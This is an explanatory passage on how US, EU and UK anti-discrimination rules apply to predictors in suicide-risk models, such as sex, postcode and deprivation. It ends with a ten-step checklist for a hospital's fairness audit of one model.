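Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in certain health programmes based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care (section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs "measure" any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

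A hospital can still use sex as a predictor. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* explains that the rule is not meant to hinder the use of such tools. The rule does not specify a fairness criterion or how large a difference is acceptable.

According to the National Law Review, the rule excludes administrative uses such as billing, scheduling and staffing when they are unrelated to clinical decisions. A flag that prompts a suicide-risk interview is a clinical use. The rule covers organisations that receive federal funding, programmes run by the Department of Health and Human Services, and the public insurance exchanges. The Department of Veterans Affairs is separate from Health and Human Services, so REACH VET appears to fall outside the rule.

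The word "measure" limits how far the duty to identify and reduce risk covers proxy variables. The Barwon predictor "male and postcode changes" would trigger the duty, but "postcode changes" alone probably would not. Removing sex as an input might also take a model off the hospital's list of tools to check, even if the model could still infer sex from prescriptions and diagnoses. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for a problem.

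The duties to identify and reduce risk took effect in May 2025. Section 1557's regulations were still in the Code of Federal Regulations after the latest amendment to its health and welfare title, in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions, which makes protection for transgender patients less certain.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial suicide-risk model would probably count as high-risk. A model that a hospital builds for its own use may not, because in-house devices can be exempt from outside assessment.

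Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to prevent them. Where appropriate, their instructions must also state how well the system performs for specific groups. These duties come closer to requiring a subgroup audit than the American rule does, and they are not limited to a fixed list of traits. If a model missed poor patients more often because their records were incomplete, that could count as a bias affecting health.

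These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally scheduled them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028.

### UK equality law

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation and gender reassignment. (Northern Ireland has separate laws.) Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct sex discrimination has no such general defence.

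This distinction makes sex a legally riskier predictor than postcode. Suppose a model adds points for being male, and a man gets a call while a woman with an otherwise identical record does not. She could argue that this was direct discrimination. The hospital might answer that the two cases are not comparable because the patients' risks differ, but it could not rely only on the model being more accurate overall. A patient who objected to a postcode predictor would have to show that it disadvantaged a protected group, and the hospital could then defend it as proportionate.

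NICE says that NHS bodies planning services must also have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and reduce health inequalities, which can include inequalities between rich and poor. In Scotland and Wales, public bodies must also consider socioeconomic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions, and the UK government elected in 2024 promised to introduce the same duty in England. These duties require bodies to consider inequality but not to achieve equal results, and individuals cannot sue for damages under the socioeconomic duty.

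### Why poverty and postcode get less protection

The table shows how each law treats the predictors that suicide-risk models use.

| Predictor | US Section 1557 rule | EU AI Act (when it applies) | Equality Act 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race, age or disability | Named | Within the bias checks | Protected, though age only for adults when they use services |
| Being divorced or widowed | Not named | Only if a bias affects health, rights or a protected group | Not protected |
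| Income, benefits or insurance type | Not named | Same | Not protected |
| Postcode, moves or area deprivation | Not named | Same | Not protected |

Under American and British discrimination law, a patient can usually challenge a deprivation marker only through its effect on a protected group. Some markers are clearly linked to one. For example, most Americans under 65 who have Medicare have a disability, so a model that scored them differently could give rise to a claim of disability discrimination.

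A marker can have a much smaller effect on a protected group than on the people it describes. In the earlier constructed example, a model with an area marker flagged 6.4% of people in deprived areas and 4.6% of people elsewhere. Suppose that 40% of an ethnic minority and 20% of everyone else live in deprived areas. The model would flag 5.3% of the minority and 5.0% of everyone else. The minority would be only about 7% more likely to be flagged, while people in deprived areas would be almost 40% more likely to be flagged than people elsewhere. A court or regulator that looked only at ethnicity would find little disparity. If the model missed a poor person who lived outside a deprived area, that person would have no claim based on poverty.

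This route has also become harder in the United States, where the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact.

### What a sound audit would contain

These rules leave most of the choices to developers and hospitals. A sound audit of one model at one hospital would do the following.

1. Describe who gets a score, which outcome the model predicts and over what period, the threshold, and what staff do after a flag. If a flag can lead to a police visit or an involuntary admission, false positive rates need as much attention as missed cases.

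2. List every social predictor and interaction term, with its weight if it has one, the period it covers and how the model treats a blank field. "Male and postcode changes, 3 to 6 months before assessment" is specific enough to check, but "demographics" is not.

3. Check how completely the hospital records the outcome in each group. Clinicians could read a sample of full records, including records with no coded attempt, and the hospital could link its data to death records. Otherwise label bias can make an unfair model look fair.

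4. Count patients as well as visits, and keep all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split between training and test data. At a sensitivity of about 40%, a group needs roughly 90 independent cases for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 370 for a margin of 5.

5. Compare groups by sex, age, ethnicity, insurance or area deprivation, housing problems and amount of recent care. Patients with no ethnicity on record should form a separate group, as they did in the seven-system audit. Where there are enough cases, the audit should also examine combinations, such as women who have recently moved.

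6. Compare predicted and observed risk in each group, especially near the threshold, where a small error changes who gets help.

7. Give sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV for each group at the threshold the hospital uses, with confidence intervals. The audit should also give the number of people missed and wrongly flagged, because a ratio can hide how many people a difference affects.

8. Refit the model without each disputed predictor and, where data exist, with a direct measure in its place. Keep the total number of flags the same, and report how many more or fewer at-risk people each version finds in each group.

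9. Follow what happens after a flag. For each group, record how many people staff reached, how many accepted help, and how many had an involuntary admission or a police visit. Equal flagging does little good if staff reach one group much less often than another.

10. Decide before seeing the results which differences would make the hospital change the model or stop using it, who will make that decision, and when to repeat the audit. Patients from the affected groups should help set these limits. The hospital should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the threshold, the follow-up or the way staff record an important predictor.
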